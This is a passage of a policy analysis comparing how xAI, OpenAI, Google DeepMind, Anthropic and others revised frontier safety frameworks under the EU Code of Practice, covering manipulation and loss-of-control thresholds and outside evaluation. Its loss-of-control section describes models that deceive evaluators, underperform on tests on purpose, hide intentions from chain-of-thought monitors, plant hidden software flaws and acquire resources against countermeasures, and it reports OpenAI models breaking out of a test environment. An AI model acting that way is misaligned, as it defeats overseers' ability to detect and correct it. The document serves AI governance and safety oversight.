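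xAI changed its document more than any other company did, and changed its legal basis along the way. The version of 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, has a new title, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. SB 53 uses almost the same term for the document that it requires. In it xAI states that the framework complies with the Californian law, quotes that law's definition of catastrophic risk in full, and mentions no EU rule. The file even ends with a disclosure about training data that another Californian law requires.

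By 30 June 2026, xAI had removed the references to Californian law from its framework. xAI now uses the Code's four named risks, credits the Code for them in a footnote, and analyses each risk in the five steps of Commitment 3. It has a documented "Security Goal", a term from the Code, and promises a full assessment of its models at least once a year. It also dropped the December version's named tests and numerical limits, which makes its decisions harder for outsiders to check.

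xAI's new passages on remaining risk, internal governance and lighter tests at trigger points match OpenAI's almost word for word. OpenAI published its version a month earlier. xAI may have copied it, or both companies may have used the same source. Like OpenAI, xAI writes that it will "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but xAI's public document doesn't define any tiers.

That sentence is a reason for caution about the whole revision. A company can adopt the Code's vocabulary quickly and with little effort, and a text that follows the Code's headings may commit the company to less than the text it replaces. xAI doesn't say whether the June document is its full Framework or only a summary, so the tiers may exist in a version held by the AI Office. The published text has an effective date but lacks the version number and changelog that the Code requires for every update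 of a Framework.

It is unclear how xAI now meets California's SB 53. The June document presumably replaces the December one, since it has the same title and a later date. xAI may think the June document satisfies both the Code and SB 53, even though it doesn't name SB 53.

Microsoft had published its first framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), in February 2025, five months before the Code. It called this a first version that it expected to revise significantly over time, and it published a revision a year later. Microsoft still traces the framework to the voluntary commitments that it and fifteen other AI companies made in May 2024. It refers to the laws where it sets out which models it must screen for early signs of dangerous capabilities. These include any model that falls under the frontier rules of the EU AI Act, SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, another state law on advanced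 AI.

Microsoft runs this screening during and after training and before release, then at least every six months. If a model shows frontier capabilities, a deeper assessment follows. The revised framework tracks five capabilities. Two of them, loss of control and harmful manipulation, have the same names as risks in the Code. An appendix contains a change log, which xAI's June text lacks.

GovAI's author tentatively welcomed Google's decision to keep one framework, and added that colleagues had previously argued that a separate compliance document was unnecessary. This view has merit because readers don't have to work out which of two texts decides whether a model is released. If the single framework is also the company's Framework under the Code, any change to it requires a changelog and a copy to the AI Office. Anthropic could rewrite its voluntary policy in February 2026 without either.

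Anthropic and OpenAI also have a case for keeping a voluntary policy separate from the compliance document. Once a framework has legal force, every promise in it is something the company can breach, so its lawyers will want to keep the promises few. A separate policy leaves room for commitments that no law requires, and both companies say that this is the purpose of theirs. Their case depends on the voluntary policies continuing to go further than the compliance documents. OpenAI's policy already falls behind on harmful manipulation, a risk that appears only in its compliance document.

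### Amazon, Cohere and Mistral

Amazon had a framework before the Code, the *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, and seems to have published no later version. In it, Amazon promises to update the text as models and the science of AI safety advance. Amazon may be preparing a revision. In its answers for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme under which AI companies describe how they manage risk, it mentions working with outsiders on threat modelling and updated capability thresholds. It also refers readers to the existing framework for its security practices.

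Cohere, a smaller developer that signed the whole Code, also had a public framework. In December 2025, METR's list of company policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included Cohere's *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* and gave no date for an update. This is weak evidence that Cohere left the text unchanged, because the list also shows no update for Meta, although the Future of Life Institute dates version 1.1 of Meta's framework to 14 July 2025. Whether Cohere has revised its framework since December is unknown. It may not have needed to if it has no model with systemic risk.

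Mistral, the best-known European developer among the signatories, appears to have no public framework. METR knew of none in December 2025, and no framework from 2026 has turned up. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral last on safety and gave it, xAI and DeepSeek failing grades. xAI has a framework despite its grade, so a failing grade doesn't prove that Mistral lacks one. Mistral may have sent one to the AI Office without publishing a summary, which the Code allows in some cases.

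## Which risks did the signatories add?

The main risk the signatories added is harmful manipulation. No large signatory's framework covered it in July 2025. Google added it that September, and Microsoft included it in its February 2026 revision. Anthropic probably added it in March, OpenAI did so in May, and xAI's text of 30 June also covers it. The companies also changed how they treat loss of control, but they had already done some work on that risk. Amazon and Mistral appear to have added no risks publicly.

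According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added sections in 2025 on manipulation, autonomous replication and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Most frameworks still focused on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. A minority also covered risks such as large-scale unlawful discrimination or child sexual exploitation.

The signatories' new lists are mostly limited to the Code's four named risks, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls a "mandatory floor". OpenAI and xAI name only those four. Anthropic's compliance document covers the same four and includes sabotage by AI systems alongside loss of control. Google names weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, plus a category that combines misalignment with models that speed up AI research. None of these companies has publicly added any of the Code's other candidate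 risks, such as concentration of power.

A company can easily add a risk to its list, but the addition affects what happens to a model only if the company also sets out four things: a definition of the risk, a threshold for the level of capability at which it becomes serious, an evaluation that tests for that level, and a safeguard it must apply when a model reaches it. Each addition can be checked for these four things.

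### Anthropic's revised compliance document

Anthropic left out harmful manipulation when it announced its *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, but its *Transparency Hub*, a web page on safety practices, included the risk by July 2026.

Anthropic had revised the framework in the meantime. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers change their safety frameworks, Zhu (2026) found a changelog in Anthropic's document that describes four versions: the original, version 1.1 (2 March 2026), version 1.2 (8 June) and version 2 (24 July). One entry, which appears to belong to version 1.1, records that Anthropic introduced "nascent" risk tiers for harmful manipulation. The web page is also consistent with a date before version 2, because Anthropic last updated it on 23 July and it already included the risk.

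The contents of the December text are harder to establish. Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the portal that hosted them, so, as Zhu points out, readers can't verify Anthropic's account of what it changed. The original might have mentioned manipulation without setting tiers, though it would then be odd for the announcement to leave out one of four risks.

Anthropic did not add the new risk to its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the August 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the policy had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for autonomous AI research and development. By July 2026, the risks Anthropic listed for the policy were chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields. Anthropic had added misalignment and seemingly dropped nuclear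 and radiological weapons, which now appear only in the compliance document, as do cyberattacks and manipulation. Anthropic studies cybersecurity and election integrity outside the policy, as it did in 2025, but without thresholds that oblige it to act.

OpenAI's two documents differ in the same way. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, and it added manipulation only to the compliance document.

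### What the companies mean by manipulation

OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as risks from the strategic distortion of human behaviour. Its examples are influence operations, election interference, and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes.

These are all campaigns aimed at the public. The Code's definition also includes manipulating people who make high-stakes decisions, which can happen without a public campaign. For example, someone could use a model to deceive a single central bank official. OpenAI's definition is open-ended enough to include this case, but nothing else in the document addresses it.

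OpenAI's new document also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework. Its definition includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The definition isn't limited to these harms, so it could also cover a rigged election that met neither threshold.

Google DeepMind uses a broader definition that doesn't depend on politics. It covers the risk that people misuse models with "high manipulative capabilities" in ways that could reasonably result in large-scale harm. The definition is somewhat circular because it leaves "manipulative" undefined, and it doesn't separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion.

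The definition in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) is almost identical to Google's. xAI credits the Code for its terminology in a footnote, but nearly the same sentence had appeared in Google's framework nine months earlier.

Both definitions require a person who misuses the model, so they would not cover a model that manipulates its users without anyone asking it to. xAI addresses part of that problem under loss of control, where it measures how prone its models are to deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

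### Google's threshold and the missing ones

Google is the only one of the four companies whose wording for a manipulation threshold is easy to find in public. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind set a "critical capability level", its term for a level at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google took no precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it meets all of these conditions:

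- it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour;
- it can do so in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified;
- the change happens over the course of people's interactions with the model;
- one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale as a result.

"Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, which gives testers a useful baseline. But Google doesn't name the high-stakes contexts or specify how large a change is substantial or how much harm is severe, so two competent teams could test the same model and disagree about whether it had reached the level.

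Google called the level exploratory and warned that it might change substantially. Seven months later, in version 3.1, Google DeepMind kept the wording and the warning, and changed only the security it recommends for a model that reaches the level.

Google calls the lower class of thresholds in version 3.1 "tracked capability levels". A model reaches the CBRN level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of a CBRN attack. Another level covers stealth and situational awareness. Google set none for manipulation, so no level applies to a model that could, for example, swing a local referendum but not cause harm on a severe scale. Google may add more levels as its analysis develops.

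OpenAI set no threshold for manipulation in its public text. The section on risk tiers has a table for each of the other three risks but only one short paragraph on manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach there as exploratory because the field is so new. It adds that "this risk tier is subject to further research", although the section contains no such tier. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI promises to review the risk tiers for each category before it accepts a model's remaining risk, but the public text has none for manipulation.

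xAI publishes no tiers for any risk. Its framework has separate subsections on CBRN, loss of control and cyberattacks, but none on manipulation. Beyond the definition, manipulation gets only the general promises that xAI makes about every risk on its list.

The Code requires measurable tiers for manipulation too, so OpenAI's and xAI's Frameworks are incomplete unless the companies have given their tiers to the AI Office.

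### Tests and safeguards for manipulation

Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" before the first external release of a new frontier model, to test for the specific threats it has identified. It gives the model tools and extra computing power where appropriate, so that the results reflect what people could build with it. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, to identify models that might reach that level before the next full assessment. Later versions of a model need another full assessment only if their capabilities have increased enough to undermine the earlier conclusion.

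The framework doesn't specify the manipulation test's study design, its number of participants or the score that would trigger an alert. Companies tend to put such details in the reports they publish with individual models, so the omission is weak evidence about how much testing Google does. But it means Google could change or weaken the test without revising its framework.

If a model reached the manipulation level, Google would have to build safeguards and test whether people could get around them. It would choose the safeguards then, and the options include training the model to behave safely, monitoring its use, moderating accounts and verifying users. Google would also have to write a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. It could not release the model to outside users until an internal governance body had accepted that argument.

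Google also recommends a level of security against theft for each critical level, using a scale from RAND, a research organisation. Version 3.0 recommended level 2 for manipulation. Version 3.1 raised this to "2+", as it did for weapons and cyberattacks, to deal with insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The extra measures may include background checks, dedicated teams for insider risk and round-the-clock monitoring for intruders. Google argues against costlier measures for manipulation because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse.

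OpenAI has no comparable procedure for manipulation. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but says it is "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess this one. It prefers to monitor for misuse after release. OpenAI's general rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels still applies, but it is hard to see how manipulation could trigger that rule before a release when OpenAI has neither a tier nor a risk estimate for it.

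xAI promises state-of-the-art evaluations for every risk it identifies, and its list of possible methods includes studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. It says that it uses benchmarks for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and mentions none for manipulation. Its safeguards are also general. It trains models to decline harmful requests and gives them standing instructions to refuse, but the filters it lists are for CBRN topics.

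### Loss of control

OpenAI could have handled manipulation the way it handled loss of control. For loss of control, the Preparedness Framework had thresholds only for models that speed up AI research. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers that combine autonomy and deception.

| Tier | What the model can do on its own | How well it can deceive or evade oversight | OpenAI's examples |
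|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but falls short of expert humans | Shows basic awareness of its situation when testers draw it out, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios | Completes well-defined coding tasks; may subtly underperform on a test if someone instructs it to |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert human on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades detection by a variety of test methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought | Inserts hidden flaws in software that survive expert review; exploits gaps in monitoring if it has an incentive |
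| 3 | Outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control | Avoids detection while carrying out detailed plans; acquires resources against active countermeasures |

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers can read it for signs of bad intentions, so they lose one of their best warnings if a model can hide its intentions there.

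OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself, and expects that they may change substantially. Each tier combines a level of skill with a level of deceptiveness, and OpenAI gives no rule for a model that has one without the other, such as an expert programmer that is bad at hiding its intentions. OpenAI also gives no test scores, doesn't assign safeguards to particular tiers, and doesn't state which tier its current models have reached. Still, an outsider can read tier 2 and ask OpenAI whether a given model has reached it, which isn't possible for manipulation.

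Google moved in two directions. Version 3.0 had two levels for what it called instrumental reasoning:

1. A model reaches level 1 if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further precautions, Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.
2. A model reaches level 2 if Google can't rule this out even when it monitors the model's relevant outputs.

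Google DeepMind called this section "illustrative only" and set no rules for accepting the risk. For level 1, it suggested an automated monitor that "may" check the model's reasoning. For level 2, it proposed only future research.

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind turned level 1 into the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, with nearly the same wording. Once a model reaches this level, Google will now periodically assess the remaining risk of misalignment. The assessment also covers risky uses inside Google, such as having a model automate AI research or build security infrastructure. If Google finds the risk of internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought.

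Google dropped Level 2, the more dangerous level in its misalignment category. The nearest replacements are two critical levels for models that accelerate or automate AI research, but these measure a different ability, since a model could learn to hide from its monitors without being able to replace a team of researchers. In its changelog, Google reports that it merged the misalignment category into another one and set out a process for the tracked level, but it does not mention dropping Level 2.

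Omissions like this are common. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions and checked the material changes against the companies' own accounts. The companies failed to identify 64% of those changes by a strict standard and 30% by a lenient one. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. An AI model did the first round of coding and Zhu was the only human coder, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But the result is still a good reason to check what a company removed from its framework as well as what it added. xAI's revisions are the hardest to follow because it published no account of any of the four that Zhu identified.

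xAI now defines loss of control as the Code does. xAI promises scalable oversight, training against deception and sycophancy, and tests of AI agents in closed environments. It doesn't name the tests or set a limit that a model must stay within, and it dismisses exact scenarios as speculative. Its December text had numerical limits, so this risk now has a better definition and a weaker threshold.

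### Weapons and cyberattacks

The other two named risks changed less. OpenAI's compliance document has a category for all four kinds of CBRN weapon, while the Preparedness Framework had thresholds only for biological and chemical weapons. The wider category adds little for now, because its upper two tiers still describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI still treats nuclear and radiological weapons as a subject for research, for the same reason as before.

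Anthropic made a larger change on cyberattacks. It had no threshold for them in July 2025, and its compliance document now includes them in its system of tiers.

### The additions against the four questions

The table covers manipulation and loss of control in the four companies' current public documents. For Anthropic, it relies on the company's summary and the changelog entry.

| Developer and risk | Definition? | Threshold? | Evaluation? | Required safeguard? |
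|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, manipulation | Yes | Yes, one exploratory level without numbers | Yes, but the framework describes no specific test | Yes: a safety case and internal approval before outside release |
| OpenAI, manipulation | Yes | No | No, OpenAI is still developing an approach | Only the general rule against deploying a model with unacceptable risk |
| xAI, manipulation | Yes, in one phrase | No | Only a general promise | Only general safeguards against misuse |
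| Anthropic, manipulation | Not in the summary | Yes, "nascent" tiers | Yes, without details in the summary | An approach to mitigation, without details in the summary |
| Google, loss of control | Yes | Yes, one tracked level, with two critical levels for AI research | Yes, but the framework describes no specific test | Yes: periodic assessments, and more safeguards if the risk is unacceptable |
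| OpenAI, loss of control | Yes | Yes, three mostly exploratory tiers | Yes, without named tests or scores | Only the general rule |
| xAI, loss of control | Yes | No | Yes, with unnamed benchmarks | In part: oversight and training against deception |
| Anthropic, loss of control | Not in the summary | Yes, tiers | Yes, without details in the summary | An approach to mitigation, without details in the summary |

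### Can a developer measure manipulation before release?

OpenAI says it has no manipulation tier because testing a model before release is the wrong way to address much of this risk. It argues that influence operations, for example, are best handled by safeguards around the whole system, such as monitoring after release.

An influence operation needs accounts, money, an audience and a moment when people are paying attention. The model supplies the text, which may be the cheapest part. Laboratory tests can't reproduce the rest, and no developer could ethically interfere with a real election to find out what its model can do. Monitoring, however, lets the company see how people actually try to misuse the model. If the harm develops slowly, as Google expects, the company may also have time to respond.

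Other organisations have struggled with the same problem. Google calls its threshold exploratory, and Anthropic calls its tiers nascent. METR (2025) wrote in its example Framework that the developer defines tiers for each systemic risk, but it left the tier for manipulation blank in its August draft.

A developer can still measure part of the risk, and the Code calls for tiers of capability, not election forecasts. Google's threshold suggests how a test could work. A company could ask volunteers about their views or choices, let some of them talk to the model and give the others ordinary written material, then ask again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the readers changed their minds and 25% of those who talked to the model did. The 15-point gap would be a rough measure of the model's added influence, and a company could set a tier at 10 or 20 points. Existing research methods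 are enough for such a study.

The study would have flaws. Good arguments also change minds, so testers would have to separate deception and pressure from honest persuasion. Volunteers who know they are in a study may behave differently from voters or officials. And a 15-point gap wouldn't measure how much damage someone could do with the model.

Another kind of test checks whether a model will help with manipulation. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes evaluations built around the Code that include harmful requests about manipulation. These tests are easier to run because they need no volunteers. But they measure whether a model complies, so they can't show how persuasive its answers would be. The researchers say their dashboard is not meant to certify a model as safe or compliant.

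OpenAI's treatment of loss of control in the same document is perhaps the best argument against leaving out the manipulation tier. Loss of control is also a new field and is arguably harder to test for, because a deceptive model may behave well during the test. OpenAI still wrote three tiers for it, called most of them exploratory and reserved the right to change them, and it could have done the same for manipulation.

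Monitoring also can't replace the decision that the Code requires before release, because it produces evidence only afterwards. Even then, a company can see what people ask its model to write, but often can't tell where the text goes or whether anyone believes it. OpenAI's argument supports monitoring models after release, but it is a weak reason for not publishing a threshold.

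## What did they commit to on evaluation by outsiders?

A developer that sets its own thresholds and runs its own tests has an interest in passing. The Code therefore requires signatories to have independent evaluators test a model before release and to give outsiders access to it afterwards. OpenAI, Google and xAI do not firmly promise to do this in their accounts of how they assess risk. Anthropic has published a detailed procedure for outside review, but it is part of a voluntary policy and covers Anthropic's reports on its models rather than tests of the models.

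### The Code's rule before release

Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories, in addition to running their own tests, to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model for each systemic risk.

Evaluation by outsiders is part of the full risk assessment that a company must complete before it places a model on the market. The company must do another full assessment if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, and usually every six months for its most capable models. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still valid, so outsiders need not repeat every test.

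Companies don't have to involve outsiders in the lighter tests they run during development, so the Code probably didn't require an outside evaluator at the stage when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

An evaluator counts as independent if it doesn't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and the company doesn't control its conclusions. The Code doesn't specify how large a fee creates financial dependence. To be qualified, the evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security. It must also agree to protect any commercial secrets it will see.

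The company must give outside evaluators the same kinds of resources as its own testing teams:

- adequate access to the model, which may include its internal activations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results;
- enough time to design, run and analyse the tests, for which the Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate in most cases;
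- enough computing power and engineering support to repeat tests and fix faults that make a model look weaker than it is.

Evaluators also need to test the version with the fewest safeguards, because a test of the public version may only show that the model refuses to answer. Anyone who steals the model or gets around its refusals would have the underlying capability. But the Code qualifies much of this access with "as appropriate" and lets the company take the security risks into account, so the company could give an evaluator much less than the full list without clearly breaking the rule.

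The 20 days also affect release schedules. For a company to release a model on 1 June, ignoring public holidays, evaluators would have to start by about 4 May, using a version close enough to the final one for their results to remain valid. If the company still had to find evaluators through a public call lasting another 20 business days, it would have to open the call by about 6 April.

### Two exemptions

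Under the Code, a company can skip outside tests for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model with regard to that risk. To qualify, the new model's benchmark scores can be only slightly higher than the earlier model's, and the company must foresee no new way for the model to cause harm and no other material increase in the risk.

The earlier model must qualify as a safe reference. The company must know enough about it and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The company must also have either put the model through the full assessment and reported it to the AI Office, or released it before the Code was published. A model released before July 2025 can therefore serve as the reference even if no outsider ever tested it.

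This exemption is most useful for smaller, cheaper models. A new flagship that clearly outperforms every model the company has already assessed can't qualify, but a scaled-down version of it probably can. The allowance for minor increases may leave a loophole, since a company could move up in small steps and compare each model with the last. The Code limits this by requiring a safety margin and a written justification in the Model Report.

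The other exemption applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The company must have started looking early, for instance with a public call, and must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption may matter most for harmful manipulation, where even the developers describe their methods as exploratory. Neither a tight release schedule nor a wish to protect trade secrets qualifies as an exemption.

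### Access after release

Measure 3.5 sets a separate rule that applies once the model is on the market. The company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought if available, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. A model that is similarly safe or safer is also exempt from this rule, but failing to find evaluators does not exempt the company.

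The rule also protects the evaluators. The company may not train its models on their tests without permission or retaliate against them for publishing, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing user data. It may delay publication for at most 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

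Signatories must publish their criteria for selecting external evaluators, so this is one of the few duties that outsiders can check. The public frameworks of OpenAI and xAI don't include these criteria, although the companies may have published them elsewhere.

Most of the other evidence goes to the AI Office. In its Model Report, a company must include any available reports by outside evaluators and explain why it chose those evaluators, what access they had and whether their findings influenced its decision to proceed. If it used no outside evaluators, it must explain which exemption applied. The evaluators control the publication of their findings and may send details of their access straight to the AI Office.

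The Code gives evaluators no power to block a release. A company could receive a critical report, disagree with it and go ahead, as long as it could justify to the AI Office why the remaining risk was acceptable.

### The wording in the frameworks

| Developer and text | What the company writes about outsiders | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | It "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | OpenAI states no trigger |
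| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1, April 2026 | It will "involve external parties to help inform and guide the approach" | "Where required or appropriate" |
| xAI, framework of December 2025 | It "may" publish information for third-party review and give outside red teams unredacted versions | "As necessities dictate" |
| xAI, framework of June 2026 | No passage on independent evaluators or third-party review | Not applicable |
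| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, July 2026 | Outside parties run evaluations "as appropriate", and outside reviewers assess some Risk Reports | The review is compulsory in narrow circumstances, described below |

The experts OpenAI has in mind may include independent third-party evaluators. They could help assess a risk, test the safeguards of a model that is approaching a new tier, or advise the internal group that reviews a proposed release. OpenAI also counts "resource-intensive third party evaluations" among the evidence it considers when judging whether a model has reached a threshold, but it doesn't promise to commission any.

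This is arguably less firm than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, in which the company at least named a situation where it would work with third parties. OpenAI is more definite about computer security, saying that internal and external assessments, including penetration tests and formal audits, validate its controls.

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it "may use" external evaluators. In version 3.1, it plans to involve outside experts "as needed" when a model comes close to a critical capability level, and to review external evaluations "as appropriate". It also uses the word "required" without saying who might require it to involve outsiders. The Code does require this, so the word can be read as a promise to follow the Code's rule, but Google's wording doesn't tell readers what that rule is.

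xAI moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025, xAI had a section headed "Public transparency and third-party review", which promised less than its title. It was mainly a list of information that xAI might publish, such as benchmark results and a survey of employees. It didn't commit xAI to letting anyone test a model.

Elsewhere in the December text, xAI reported that independent third parties had tested its models on realistic cyberattack tasks and found them less capable than a human professional. It used this result to justify relying on its basic refusal policy against cyberattacks. It also named RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, among the organisations that helped it identify the critical steps in making biological and chemical weapons. Outsiders therefore influenced specific decisions, although xAI had made no general promise to involve them.

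By June 2026, xAI had removed all of this. In closely matching sentences, OpenAI and xAI both say that they consider additional evidence when they judge whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's examples are red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave) by human experts, expert consultations and third-party evaluations. xAI lists only the red-teaming. It still mentions expert interviews as a way to gather background information, but not as a check on its own tests.

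A framework that says "may" probably doesn't breach the Code by itself. The AI Office might hold a fuller version, and the signatory has committed to Appendix 3.5 directly, so weaker wording in its framework doesn't release it from the rule. xAI's silence is harder to defend than OpenAI's "may", since outside evaluation is part of the risk assessment that a Framework is meant to describe.

The companies also have a legal reason to write cautiously. According to METR's guide to regulations on advanced AI, California's SB 53 requires developers to describe their engagement with third parties in their frameworks, and makes the commitments in those frameworks legally binding. A sentence with "may", such as OpenAI's, describes some engagement but gives a court little to enforce.

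### Anthropic's review of its Risk Reports

Anthropic's procedure dates from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, which introduced Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes these every three to six months, and they cover all its publicly released models and some that it uses only internally. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that it "will work toward a practice of seeking comprehensive, public external review" of the reports. It calls this an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for such work.

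The binding minimum is much narrower than the aim. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a Risk Report meets both of these conditions:

1. It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's models would have to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress would have to accelerate dramatically, probably because AI was automating the research. By Anthropic's definition, a year would have to bring as much progress as two years would otherwise.
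2. It is "significantly redacted", so that someone with only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether Anthropic's conclusions were right.

Limiting the review to heavily redacted reports makes sense if it substitutes for public scrutiny, because outsiders can assess a nearly complete report themselves. Limiting it to models that cross the threshold for AI research is harder to justify. A model that could help a well-resourced team develop a new biological weapon wouldn't trigger the review unless it also crossed that threshold, even if Anthropic had heavily redacted its report.

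Anthropic widened the rule slightly in version 3.2, on 29 April 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors, may now choose to request a review of any Risk Report, even when the rule doesn't automatically require one. The trust must also approve the reviewers.

Anthropic's standard for reviewers is stricter than the Code's in some respects. Reviewers must understand how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead, for example because a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. Neither the reviewers, their superiors nor their organisation may have a financial stake in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors must also have no close personal ties to anyone at the company. Anthropic also rules out teams whose success depends entirely on continued work with AI companies like itself.

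Anthropic must show the reviewers the whole report, except what it has to withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights, although since version 3.4 it can divide the sections among several reviewers. They assess the evidence and reasoning, state where they disagree, recommend ways to reduce the risk, and judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings. Apart from confidential information, they can publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review.

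The timing weakens the outside review. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the trust. The outside reviewers receive it within a week of the board, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. They may find a serious flaw only after the executives have acted on the report. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review finished before the board's review, and may require this later.

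Even a thorough review of this kind wouldn't satisfy Appendix 3.5, because the reviewers examine Anthropic's account of its models and the policy doesn't give them the models to test. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports on a schedule that isn't tied to model releases, so a new model can come out months before the next report, although Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable. Because the policy is voluntary, Anthropic could abolish the review without changing its compliance document, but it would still have to answer to the AI Office for the outside tests the Code requires.

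### What outsiders have done in practice

Anthropic tried out this kind of review before it wrote the rule. METR reviewed the company's 2025 pilot Risk Report with access to unredacted internal material, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark the conclusions that rested on this non-public evidence, so that readers could tell which ones they had to take on trust. Separately from the review, METR had measured the length of software tasks that several Claude models could complete.

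SecureBio later published a pilot review of another Risk Report. By October 2026, it was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings, which would conflict with the publication rights in the Responsible Scaling Policy, so Anthropic presumably doesn't regard this as the formal review that the policy describes. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

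These reviews don't replace tests of a particular model before release. Companies usually describe such tests in a system card, a public document that accompanies a new model, and OpenAI says it publishes details of its risk assessments there. The Code doesn't require the public version of a Model Report to name the outside testers or state how long they had and which version of the model they tested. A company can give the AI Office all these details and include much less in its system card.

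### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress. The first step of his plan was to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. The team can't share what it learns, even with METR colleagues who work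 with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic is creating three levels of access:

- At the lowest level, evaluators such as SecureBio investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
- At the highest level, which only METR has reached, they have access close to that of employees and similar rights to publish.

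METR has a much stronger position than the public frameworks of OpenAI, Google or xAI give any outside reviewer. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far. Anthropic may have conceded some of this in negotiation. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and one of its sources said Anthropic had recently become more open.

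Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. Clubic notes that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. A large difference is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas banks don't choose their examiners. Reuters reported that experts have raised this concern about both companies. The Code has the same weakness, because signatories pick their own evaluators, though they have to explain their choice to the AI Office.

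Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have tied its pledge to the Code. UA.News and Clubic trace Anthropic's arrangement to Amodei's proposal, and both also mention the White House accord, which Anthropic signed along with OpenAI, Google and xAI. UA.News describes the accord as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. xAI thus publicly promised outside evaluation only months after removing the subject from its framework.

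METR's work inside Anthropic could still help the company comply with the Code. Anthropic wants evaluators with no financial or operational dependence on it, which is close to the Code's definition of independence, and the access it gives METR may well exceed what Appendix 3.5 requires. But METR would have to test each new model before release, and Anthropic would need qualified evaluators for every systemic risk, including harmful manipulation. At the lowest level of access, Anthropic also keeps the right to refuse publication. After release, a signatory can't normally block evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, so Anthropic would have to give up that right to count an evaluator at that level towards Measure 3.5.

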